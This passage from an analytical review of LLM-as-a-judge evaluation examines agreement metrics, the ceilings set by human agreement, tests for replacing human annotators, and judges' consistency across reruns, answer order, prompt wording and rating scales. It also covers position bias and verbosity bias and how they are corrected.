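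On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human label between 79% and 85% of the time, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Norman and colleagues call this difference "kappa deflation" and put its average at 38.6 percentage points. They attribute it to lucky matches, which raw agreement counts. As a rule of thumb, they write that a judge with 85% agreement on MT-Bench has a kappa of about 0.48.

Chance agreement cannot account for a gap that large. If the chance rate is one third, the rate Norman and colleagues mention, a raw agreement of 0.85 becomes a kappa of 0.78. If it is one half, kappa is 0.70. Kappa would fall to 0.48 only if the chance rate were 71%. With two labels, both graders would then have to use one particular label more than 80% of the time, but Norman and colleagues describe MT-Bench's labels as balanced.

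The rest of the gap seems to come from ties. The paper defines raw agreement as the share of matches among items where the human label is not a tie. It doesn't explicitly state whether kappa excludes the same items, but its discussion of kappa lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B or tie, which suggests that kappa includes ties.

A rough calculation supports this reading. Zheng and colleagues' counts imply that about 22% of human votes over both turns were ties. A judge that never declared a tie, picked A and B equally often, and matched people on 85% of the other 78% of votes would have a raw agreement of 0.78 × 0.85, or 0.66, on all items. Chance agreement would be 0.39, since the judge has an even chance of matching any vote that isn't a tie. Kappa would then be (0.66 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.45. In the study, Claude Sonnet 4 had 84% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.44. A judge that recognised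 some of the ties would do slightly better, as several did.

On this reconstruction, about half of the 40-point drop comes from putting the ties back and half from correcting for chance. We can check this against RewardBench, whose labels contain no ties and are split equally between the two positions. GPT-5.4 matched 94.0% of them, so correcting for chance alone should give a kappa of 0.88, and Norman and colleagues report 0.879.

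The study's advice to publish kappa next to raw agreement is still good, provided that both cover the same items. But a kappa of 0.48 does not show that a judge is worse than a person, because the study has no figure for agreement between people. In the MT-Bench votes, kappa between people was about 0.45 to 0.51 with ties included. The best judges of early 2026 thus agreed with people roughly as much as GPT-4 and the human voters had in 2023.

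GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench, 0.451 and 0.457, but GPT-5.4 was far better at recognising correct answers on JudgeBench, so the similar kappas don't mean that judges had stopped improving. A more likely explanation is that good judges had already reached a limit set by the human votes.

### How well a perfect judge could do

A judge that always sides with the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Agreement between two people is therefore not an upper limit on a judge's score, though it is often treated as one. It is the score of a judge that behaves like one more person. Zheng and colleagues explain the difference in their appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds.

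The best possible judge can agree with a random person more often than two random people agree with each other. The size of the gap depends on how the disagreement is spread over the questions. Let *q* be the share of people who prefer the more popular answer to a question. The best possible judge always picks that answer, so it agrees with a random person with probability *q*. Two random people agree with probability *q*² + (1 − *q*)².

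If the share of people who prefer the more popular answer, *q*, is the same for every question, the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench's first turn implies that *q* is about 0.89. A perfect judge would then agree with people 89% of the time. At the other extreme, people might be unanimous on 62% of questions and evenly split on the other 38%. Two people would still agree 81% of the time (0.62 + 0.19), but so would the best possible judge, because any verdict on an evenly split question matches only half of people. With ties excluded, the ceiling is therefore between 81% and 89%, and GPT-4's agreement was 85%. From these figures alone, GPT-4 might have had several points left to gain or none.

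Zheng and colleagues tried to measure directly the highest agreement a judge could be expected to reach, by comparing each person with the majority of human votes on the same question. They counted half an agreement when the votes were evenly divided. On the first turn, excluding ties, people agreed with the majority 90% of the time and GPT-4 did so 85% of the time. Including ties, the gap widened to 81% against 67%.

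Much of that gap may arise because a person's own vote counts towards the majority. On the first turn, the team could compare GPT-4 with 1,343 individual votes but only 821 majority votes, which suggests an average of about 1.6 voters for each pair of answers. When only two people vote, each matches the "majority" completely if they agree, and gets half credit for matching their own vote if they disagree. If they agree with probability *p*, each therefore agrees with the majority at a rate of *p* + (1 − *p*)/2.

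| MT-Bench votes | Two humans agree | Predicted human–majority agreement | Reported human–majority agreement | GPT-4 and the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First turn, with ties | 63% | 81.5% | 81% | 67% |
| First turn, without ties | 81% | 90.5% | 90% | 85% |
| Second turn, with ties | 67% | 83.5% | 83% | 68% |
| Second turn, without ties | 82% | 91% | 91% | 85% |

The prediction matches every reported figure to within a percentage point. The 90% thus seems to add almost no information to the 81% it came from. It also favors people over GPT-4, because people's own votes counted toward the majority and GPT-4's did not. A fairer method is to compare a person and a judge with the same group of other people, as Dubois and colleagues did in AlpacaFarm.

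The limit also depends on who votes. Zheng and colleagues cast some of the votes, and on the first turn GPT-4 agreed with them in 92% of non-tied cases, compared with 83% for the recruited labellers. On the second turn, the figures were closer, at 88% and 86%. The researchers wrote the questions and may have judged the answers more carefully. They also wrote GPT-4's instructions, so the prompt may instead have reflected their preferences.

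### Questions with more than one defensible verdict

An even split among voters can mean that half of them made a mistake or that both verdicts are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study the second case, which they call rating indeterminacy, in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They trace it to items that lack context and to instructions that define a quality such as toxicity too loosely.

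In most studies, each grader gives a single verdict, even when the grader could defend several. Guerdan and colleagues call this forced choice. They propose asking instead for a response set, which contains every verdict the grader considers reasonable, because very different opinions can produce identical forced choices. In the table below, people who could accept either verdict on a comment choose each one half the time.

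| Only "toxic" is reasonable | Only "not toxic" is reasonable | Either is reasonable | Forced choices for "toxic" | People who could accept "toxic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| 0% | 30% | 70% | 35% | 70% |

A moderator who removes any comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic would keep the first comment and remove the other two. Someone who saw only the forced choices could not tell the three comments apart. Guerdan and colleagues prove that response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the task has an option for every combination of reasonable verdicts. For a yes-or-no question, this means adding "maybe" and telling graders to use it when both answers are reasonable.

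Forced choices can also misrepresent the judge. When people and a judge would both accept either label for a comment, people may usually choose "not toxic" while the judge usually chooses "toxic". They will then appear to disagree, even though both would accept either answer. A judge that chooses the same label as people in such cases will get a high agreement score, even if it interprets the comments less accurately.

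Across 11 rating tasks, Guerdan and colleagues found that choosing a judge by its forced-choice agreement could lead to one that performed about 30% worse than the judge chosen using response sets. In their toxicity example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices and Mistral Small ranked second to last, but Mistral Small ranked first on response sets.

That reversal depends partly on an assumption. The toxicity data contained only forced choices, so the team had to model what share of the people who answered "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". In one version of the analysis, with five judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the best choice when that share was 20% or less but fell well behind at 30%. The example shows that the ranking can flip, but only asking people directly would establish whether it does.

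MT-Bench's tie button can record two different judgments as the same vote. One voter may call a tie because the answers are equally good in every way. Another may do so because A is more accurate and B more imaginative, and could defend a vote for either. Voters were asked to use the button sparingly, which pushed the second kind of voter towards choosing one answer. Some of the disagreement between voters, which limits how closely any judge can match them, may therefore come from the question they were asked, and better judges would not reduce it.

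### A stricter test for replacing people

Even if an LLM judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with each other, that does not necessarily mean it can replace one of them. With few votes, the difference between a person and a clearly worse judge may not be statistically significant. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes the alt-test, which treats a judge as unable to replace a person unless there is statistical evidence that it can.

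The alt-test needs several people who have all labelled the same items. The researcher sets one person aside, measures how well that person's labels and the judge's labels each match those of the remaining people, and repeats this for each person in turn. The judge passes if the results show that it falls short of the people it would replace by no more than a margin fixed in advance. This avoids the flaw in MT-Bench's majority figures, because neither the judge nor the person set aside contributes to the labels they are compared with. In experiments with ten datasets, six models and four ways of prompting, models could sometimes replace people, and closed models such as GPT-4o did better than the open ones.

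The requirement that the same people label every item rules out many datasets. MT-Bench would not qualify, since its voters saw different questions. In *AltRA-Test*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) found that 11 of the 20 datasets they wanted to use did not qualify, so they designed a version of the test without this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item, but the labelers can differ from item to item.

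Their test draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, then makes a copy in which the judge's label replaces one of the three. It calculates the agreement within each set of labels using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that can handle more than two graders. The judge may lower agreement by up to a tenth of the distance between human agreement and 1. If human agreement is 0.60, agreement in the mixed set may fall to 0.56, and if it is 0.90, to 0.89. The test repeats this procedure hundreds of times, and the judge passes if it stays within the margin in at least 95% of the samples.

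Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, on up to 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Taking each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised the pass rate to 47%. This higher rate is somewhat inflated, because each extra attempt gives a judge another chance to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt.

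There is some evidence that the test identifies the right judges. On one image dataset with known correct labels, human annotators were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

Whether a judge passed depended mainly on the task. Every text judge passed on CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews, and no judge passed on the datasets about persuasion, hate speech or loneliness. The models did poorly even on some tasks where people agreed closely. People agreed at 0.90 on the loneliness labels, and replacing one of three human labels with the best judge's cut this to 0.61. MultiPref, a set of preferences between chatbot answers, is the closest of these datasets to MT-Bench. People agreed at only 0.28 on it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels raised the figure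 to 0.33.

Many of these datasets involve labelling text that people wrote, so the overall pass rate is a poor measure of how well models grade chatbots. The variation between tasks is more relevant, because it means good agreement on one task is weak evidence of good agreement on another. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) compared 11 judges on 20 language tasks. Norman and colleagues cite that study as the closest in scale to their own and report its advice to check a judge against human labels for the particular task before using it.

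Passing the test means little when people barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but sometimes did below that level. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that threshold. For synthetic speech, human agreement was 0.01, and a judge could replace one of the annotators without harm only because the annotators' labels shared almost no information.

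Tests of this kind also cannot detect mistakes that people and the judge share. A judge can pass by agreeing with the largest group of annotators, even if it consistently disagrees with a smaller one. When the minority's view matters, Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately for each group, which requires at least three labels per item from every group.

Finally, the test replaces one human label in three, whereas most people who use a judge want to replace all of them. A judge as good as one annotator may still be worse than the majority vote of three, because voting often cancels out independent human mistakes, and a single judge has no other votes to correct its mistakes.

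## Whether a judge repeats its verdict

Agreement figures compare people's verdicts with those a judge gave under one set of conditions. The third premise of the argument for replacing human graders is that the judge's verdicts are stable. A judge is consistent if it reaches the same verdict when nothing relevant to the quality of the answers has changed. Researchers test this by rerunning the same prompt, swapping the order of the answers, changing the instructions or the scale, and replacing the judge model. Many judges pass one of these tests but fail another.

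### Running the same prompt again

A language model writes one token at a time. At temperature 1 it picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the candidates, and at temperature 0 it takes the most likely one. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two small OpenAI models as judges at both settings. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of disagreement between repeated verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Even at temperature 0, GPT-4.1-mini changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions.

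The remaining variation probably comes from the provider's servers. They process many requests together, which can cause tiny rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks. Once one token differs, the rest of the explanation and the verdict can change too.

Inconsistency between runs is a small problem for most judges. Norman and colleagues ran 17 of their 21 judges three to five times on the same items at temperature 0. They measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means identical verdicts. On MT-Bench, alpha averaged 0.944 and ranged from 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model.

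*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports a wider spread in stability, with some judges about 40 times as stable as others, and finds that verdicts changed most often when two answers were nearly tied. But uncertainty about the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard came mainly from the choice of questions, and much less from the judge's instability. A developer making extra calls to the judge will therefore usually learn more from new questions than from repeating old ones.

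### Swapping the two answers

Repeating a prompt keeps the answers in the same order, so it cannot reveal position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. To test for position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each of MT-Bench's 80 first-turn questions twice to get pairs of similar answers. They then gave each judge every pair in both orders.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Unreadable output |
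|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 2.5% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

GPT-4's consistency fell only to 62.5% with a shorter prompt that left out the instruction to ignore the order of the answers, so the instruction seems to have helped little. Some of Claude's apparent position bias was a preference for a name. When Zheng and colleagues renamed the assistants, Claude's consistency rose to 56.2%, and it began to favour the second answer more often than the first.

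This was a deliberately hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. When GPT-4 compared answers from different models, it was more consistent if the models differed more in quality. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 67.5% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude, and on 98.8% of pairs from GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-13B. Consistency also varied by subject. It was 86% for mathematics and for coding, 42% for writing and 36% for the humanities. These figures measure only whether the judge made the same choice twice, so a consistent verdict in mathematics could still be wrong.

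*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) had reported the problem a few weeks earlier, using the questions and grading prompt from the Vicuna blog post. With ChatGPT as the judge, Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 2 of the 80 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when it came second. Choosing the order could therefore make Vicuna look much better than ChatGPT. With GPT-4 as the judge, swapping the order changed the result for 46.3% of the same pairs, but for only 5.0% when Vicuna's opponent was the much weaker Alpaca-13B.

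In that experiment ChatGPT favoured the second answer, whereas GPT-3.5, the model behind it, favoured the first in the MT-Bench test. The two studies used different prompts and answers. The direction of a model's bias is therefore not fixed, and researchers cannot correct for it with a figure from another study.

Newer results are similar. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three models compare summaries from SummEval in both orders. It counted 908 pairs as biased for Claude Haiku 4.5, which chose whichever summary came second on 794 of them and whichever came first on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 biased pairs, which split 68 to 38 between the two positions, less evenly than chance would suggest. But Claude Haiku 4.5 showed only a slight position bias on MT-Bench in the study by Norman and colleagues.

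### Perfectly repeatable and still biased

Norman and colleagues show each judge every pair of answers in both orders. They define position bias as the distance between 50% and the share of comparisons that the answer in position A wins, so a judge that ignores position scores 0. Their 21 judges ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. The table shows six judges for which they also measured repeatability.

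| Judge | Agreement with itself on reruns, MT-Bench | Position bias, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, MT-Bench | Verdicts changed by swapping, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 0.192 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
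| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.888 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% |

Qwen 3 8B is the most repeatable judge in the study and also the most biased by position, a combination Norman and colleagues call a paradox. Position bias can itself make a judge repeatable. A judge that always picks the first answer will give the same verdict every time it sees the same prompt, yet choose the other answer when the order is swapped. Qwen 3 8B picks by position on some pairs and by content on the rest, and rerunning the prompts in a fixed order cannot show which pairs are which.

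On MT-Bench, MiniMax M2.7 changes its verdict almost as often as Qwen 3 8B when the two answers swap places, but its position bias is small. Its changes must therefore favor the first answer about as often as the second, which is consistent with its low repeatability. If a researcher always puts one candidate first, MiniMax's inconsistency mostly adds noise, while Qwen's systematically helps or hurts that candidate.

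If there are no ties, the stated formula for bias cannot give a value above half the rate of changed verdicts, because a pair with a consistent winner contributes one win to each position. For Qwen 3 8B, that limit would be about 0.095, but the published figure is 0.192. Gemini 2.5 Flash's figure is also about twice its limit. Either ties distort the calculation or the published figures are on a scale twice as wide as the formula implies. In both cases, the large differences between judges remain.

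On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, the median rate of changed verdicts rose from 9% to 17%, but it fell for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on that benchmark. A plausible explanation is that a judge able to work out which answer is correct keeps choosing it when the order changes, while a weaker judge relies on position.

Temperature has little effect on this kind of instability on hard pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured the instability of two Qwen3 models' preferences within a pair at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The smaller model's instability score stayed at about 0.13 on easy pairs and 0.38 on hard ones at every temperature. The larger model was slightly less stable on both.

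### Reversals that noise cannot explain

A judge may reverse its verdict after a swap because it follows position or because it is simply unsure. The reversal rate can sometimes tell these apart. Suppose a judge compares answers X and Y, has no interest in their order, and picks X with probability *p* each time, independently. It reverses if it picks X and then Y, or Y and then X:

*R* = *p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*) = ½ − 2(*p* − ½)²

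The squared term is never negative, so *R* is at most ½, which it reaches when the judge is tossing a fair coin. Averaging over questions with different values of *p* cannot lift it above ½ either. A judge that reverses more than half of its verdicts must therefore be responding to the order. (If a tie counts as a third possible verdict, the limit is two thirds.)

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) applied this test to judges from four families of open models. Each judged 1,164 pairs in both orders, and overall the two orders produced different winners for 55.4% of the pairs.

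| Judge family | Pairs reversed after swapping |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 78.8% |
| Yi 1.5 | 53.4% |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 42.1% |

The panel's rate is above 50% only because of Gemma, since the other three average 47.6%. Yi's rate is only slightly above the limit, and the excess could be partly luck because some pairs share questions. Awuni and colleagues conclude that the reversal rate alone cannot show whether Llama and Qwen are unsure or mildly biased.

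Nearly all the reversals favored the answer shown first, whereas random reversals would have split evenly between the two positions. Across the panel, the first answer won 77.8% of the time. If *F* is the share of pairs on which the first answer wins in both orders and *S* is the share on which the second does, then the first answer's overall share of wins, leaving out ties, is ½ + (*F* − *S*)/2. So *F* − *S* must be about 55.6%. This is almost the same as the 55.4% of pairs whose verdicts reversed, so *S* must be close to zero. Since each family judged the same number of pairs, nearly all the reversals by Llama and by Qwen must also have favored the first answer.

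Awuni and colleagues also calculate how often a judge would reverse its verdict if it ignored content and picked the first answer with probability *q*. The reversal rate would be *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never below ½. Gemma's rate corresponds to a *q* of about 0.88, but a judge that always picks the first answer on 79% of pairs and judges the rest by content would have the same rate. This mixture fits Yi better, because Yi rarely reversed towards the second answer. If Yi ignored content on every pair, its reversal rate would imply that it picked the second answer in both orders on about 14% of pairs.

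In the MT-Bench test, Claude-v1 chose whichever answer came first on 75% of pairs, far more than noise alone could explain. GPT-4's verdict changed with the order on 35% of pairs. Noise could explain that rate, but on those pairs GPT-4 favoured the first answer six times as often as the second.

### What the remedies discard

Zheng and colleagues judge each pair of candidates in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as a tie. This prevents either one from winning through position alone, but it doubles the number of calls to the judge.

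Counting reversed verdicts as ties also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. Suppose a judge compares X and Y on 100 questions, in both orders. X wins both orders on 30, Y wins both on 15, and the verdict reverses with the order on 55. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 57.5%, although X won two thirds of the pairs with a consistent verdict. Candidates' scores will appear closer together when the judge follows position more often.

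Awuni and colleagues saw this shrinkage when they measured how much extra support judges gave candidates from their own model family. The extra support was 6.7 percentage points when reversed pairs counted as ties and 21.1 points on the consistent pairs alone. The larger figure is not a better estimate, because the consistent pairs are a selected group and steadier judges contribute more of them.

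If the judge gives scores, averaging them over the two orders keeps more information than the tie rule. When X gets 9 and Y gets 6 in one order, and X gets 7 and Y gets 8 in the other, the tie rule records a draw. The averages are 8 and 7, so X wins. Wang and colleagues tested averaging against the majority verdict of three members of their team. They collected six scores per answer from GPT-4, either all in one order or three in each. Accuracy rose from 60.9% with one order to 62.5% with both, and for ChatGPT it rose from 55.6% to 58.7%. On 80 questions, those gains equal one to three questions. Averaging is a sound way to balance the order, but the experiment is only weak evidence that it brings verdicts closer to people's.

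Another option is to model the order effect. *DIAL* (2026) builds on the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the strength of competitors from who beat whom. In the simplest version of that model with an order effect, the log-odds that the first answer wins equal the first candidate's strength minus the second's, plus a constant for being first. The reversed pairs help estimate the constant and are evidence that the two candidates are close. The estimates are only as good as the model, and a single constant would miss a bias that is strong for essays and absent for arithmetic.

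Random assignment needs only one call per pair, fewer than any of these methods. Position then favours neither candidate on average, although individual verdicts stay unreliable. Many studies don't even randomise the order. *Pinned and Still Unstable* always placed the reference answer first and the candidate second, and acknowledges that a position preference could have shifted its absolute win rates.

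Zheng and colleagues also tried putting three examples of good judgments in the prompt. GPT-4's consistency rose from 65.0% to 77.5%, but its agreement with people hardly changed and the calls cost four times as much. GPT-3.5's consistency rose too, but it went from favoring the first answer to favoring the second.

Grading one answer at a time avoids the effect of answer order, but a rubric still lists its contents in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with a fixed rubric order to rankings made with balanced orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least overall bias, the top-ranked answer changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. A judge with almost no average bias can still change individual scores enough to alter which answer wins.

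### Rewording the instructions

*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) tested both rerunning a judge's prompt and rewording it. The judge labeled scientific questions, a task closer to annotation than to grading chatbots. Two identical reruns agreed with the original outcome labels at kappas of 0.95 and 0.91, but a reworded prompt with the same meaning agreed at only 0.68. Replacing the label names with neutral codes, while keeping the definitions word for word, lowered kappa to 0.57, and the judge never used the code for "posed but open". It had evidently relied on what the label names suggested as well as on their definitions.

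Changing the form of the verdict can make one judge more consistent and another less. When Zheng and colleagues asked for two scores instead of a winner, GPT-4's consistency when the order of the answers was swapped fell from 65.0% to 51.2%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 46.2% to 55.0%.

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, tried to separate the effect of wording from real differences between answers. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the exam. Here an answer takes the pupil's place and a version of the prompt takes the exam question's:

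P(rating ≥ *k*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − β*ₖ*)))

The answer's underlying quality is θ. The threshold βₖ is the quality at which the judge has a 50% chance of giving at least *k* points, and α describes how sharply its ratings change with quality. Each version of the prompt has its own α and thresholds, but an answer's θ is the same for all of them.

Choi and colleagues gave seven judges an original prompt and three altered copies, with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. They then calculated prompt consistency and marginal reliability. Prompt consistency measures how much the spread of θ among answers with the same rating varies between versions of the prompt, relative to the average spread. They accepted variation of up to 0.10. Marginal reliability is the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between answers rather than uncertainty in the estimates,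 and they required at least 0.70.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. On SummEval, GPT-4o met them for relevance, consistency and fluency but not for coherence, where the variation was 0.29. GPT-4o-mini had excellent prompt consistency for relevance, with a variation of 0.04, but its variation for fluency was 0.60. When the judges rated generated images, marginal reliability was high, from 0.80 to 0.96, but prompt consistency was poor throughout. A judge can thus rank the images clearly under any one prompt but use the rating scale differently after trivial edits to that prompt.

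The measure of prompt consistency depends on which answers share a rating, not on how often scores change. If a typing error in the prompt made a judge one point stricter on every answer, the measure would barely move. Individual values are also rough because the measure compares only four versions of each prompt.

More detailed instructions usually made ratings more consistent. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue reply sounded, they reduced its variation from 0.28 to 0.10, and also asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.01. But the reasoning step made GPT-4o-mini less consistent on all five criteria, although Choi and colleagues describe it as a further improvement. On naturalness, GPT-4o-mini's variation rose from 0.21 to 0.47.

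### Changing the scale

A judge that scores an answer 4 out of 5 should score it 8 out of 10. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models grade the same items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100, then converted the scores to a common range. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if the scores match exactly and falls if one scale generally produces higher scores than another.

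The judges' agreement with themselves across rating scales averaged 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where it ranged from 0.479 for a small Mistral model to 0.868 for Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the scale may not explain all of the disagreement, because the judges ran at temperature 1 and would have varied somewhat even on an identical prompt. A rerun on the same scale would have measured that variation.

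Li and colleagues also asked 12 graduate students to grade 150 of the items on all three scales. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest from 0 to 5, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 from 0 to 10 and 0.840 from 0 to 100. They recommend the shortest scale overall, but MT-Bench was an exception:

| Scale | Human–model agreement, all items | Human–model agreement, MT-Bench |
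|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.517 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.570 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.470 |

The MT-Bench column is based on 25 items, too few to show which scale is best for it. The overall differences between scales are not large either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people on the longest scale varied from 0.704 to 0.784 when only the temperature changed, which is more than the gap between the best and worst scales. The low figures for MT-Bench also make agreement look worse than it is, because the intraclass correlation is low when the answers differ little in quality. The average human and model scores on MT-Bench differed by only about 8% to 9% of the scale.

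### Replacing the judge

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested whether switching to a newer judge improves verdicts, as researchers usually expect. It used four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. It compared each judge with the next size or release on three sets of pairwise comparisons, for 18 tests in all.

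After correction for the number of tests, only two improvements were statistically significant, both from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next smallest. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. No MiniMax release was significantly better than the one before. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 model was 76.9% accurate and the smallest 77.9%. No judge came first on every dataset.

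The stronger judges were less sensitive to answer order. On LLMBar, swapping the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 model's verdicts and between 11.7% and 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. The newest MiniMax model, M2.7, was at the top of that range, so upgrading did not remove the need to test both orders.

Two judges with similar accuracy can still disagree often. If each is right on 80% of pairs but they make their mistakes on different pairs, they disagree on 40% of all pairs, which is enough to change the candidates' ranking. A developer who changes judges therefore has to regrade the earlier candidates' stored answers with the new judge before comparing them with new ones.

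The judge can also change without the developer's knowledge because, as Norman and colleagues warn, companies sometimes silently update the models behind their services. Regrading the same old answers at intervals would reveal such a change if the developer knows how much the verdicts vary when the judge stays the same.

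## Length, formatting and tone

Swapping the order of two answers gives each candidate a turn in each position, but there is no similar way to even out length, because a candidate that writes long answers tends to do so on every question. If a judge rewards length for its own sake, its errors favour the wordier candidate, and adding more questions only makes the wrong result look more certain. This would contradict the fourth premise of the argument for replacing human graders, that a judge's errors favour no one.

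Verbosity bias is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. It is easy to confuse with a reasonable preference for fuller answers. If someone asks about a drug's five serious side effects, a judge should prefer an answer that lists all five to a shorter one that lists two. A judge that prefers an answer explaining the same five twice over one explaining them once has a verbosity bias. MT-Bench's prompt makes this distinction less clear because it includes depth and level of detail as criteria, along with an instruction to ignore length.

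### The repeated-list test

To test for verbosity bias, Zheng and colleagues made answers longer without making them better. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and inserted the reworded list above the original, so a five-item list grew to ten items. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

One question asked for a definition of the central dogma of molecular biology, the processes it involves and who named it. The original answer listed transcription, which copies genetic information from DNA into RNA, and translation, which uses the RNA to make proteins. The padded answer listed both processes twice and labelled the first two items "Transcription rephrased" and "Translation rephrased". GPT-3.5 called the padded answer more detailed and accurate. Claude-v1 also preferred it and credited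 it with mentioning who coined the term, although both answers contained the same sentence naming Francis Crick. GPT-4 identified the redundancy and chose the shorter answer.

Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), and GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when given identical answers, so the failures don't simply reflect a reluctance to call ties. GPT-4's result is only partly reassuring, because with 23 answers its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 28%, and a repeated list is about the easiest kind of padding to spot.

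AlpacaEval's judge strongly favored longer answers even when the difference in length was less obvious. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the benchmark's instructions either concisely or in as much detail as possible. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time against the model's ordinary answers, and the detailed ones won 64.3%. Some of that gap may be deserved, because the concise answers probably left out details that a reader would have liked, even though the prompt asked the model to keep all the necessary information.

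### Taking length out of the win rate

Length-controlled AlpacaEval estimates how often a candidate would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. It uses a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, so that 0 means 50%):

log-odds of a win = θ + φ × tanh(Δ/σ) + ψ × γ

The first term, θ, is the difference in strength between the candidate and the baseline. In the second term, Δ is how much longer the candidate's answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this candidate depend on length. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, extra length has less effect as the difference grows. In the third term, γ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ allows for the candidate doing relatively better or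 worse on difficult instructions.

Dubois and colleagues first estimate γ for every instruction, using all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit θ, φ and ψ for each candidate separately, so that a new model doesn't change the scores of older ones. Finally, they set the length term to zero, calculate the candidate's chance of winning on each instruction, and average the results.

Suppose θ is −0.4 and φ is 1, and ignore the third term. If the candidate's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. The log-odds are then 0.36, which gives the candidate a 59% chance of winning. Removing the length term lowers the log-odds to −0.4 and the chance to 40%, so the candidate loses to the baseline more often than it wins.

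The adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range of win rates from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also reordered the leaderboard. Snorkel's Mistral-based model originally won 34.9% of comparisons, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were less than half as long, won 15.8%. After the adjustment they were nearly level, at 30.0% and 30.2%.

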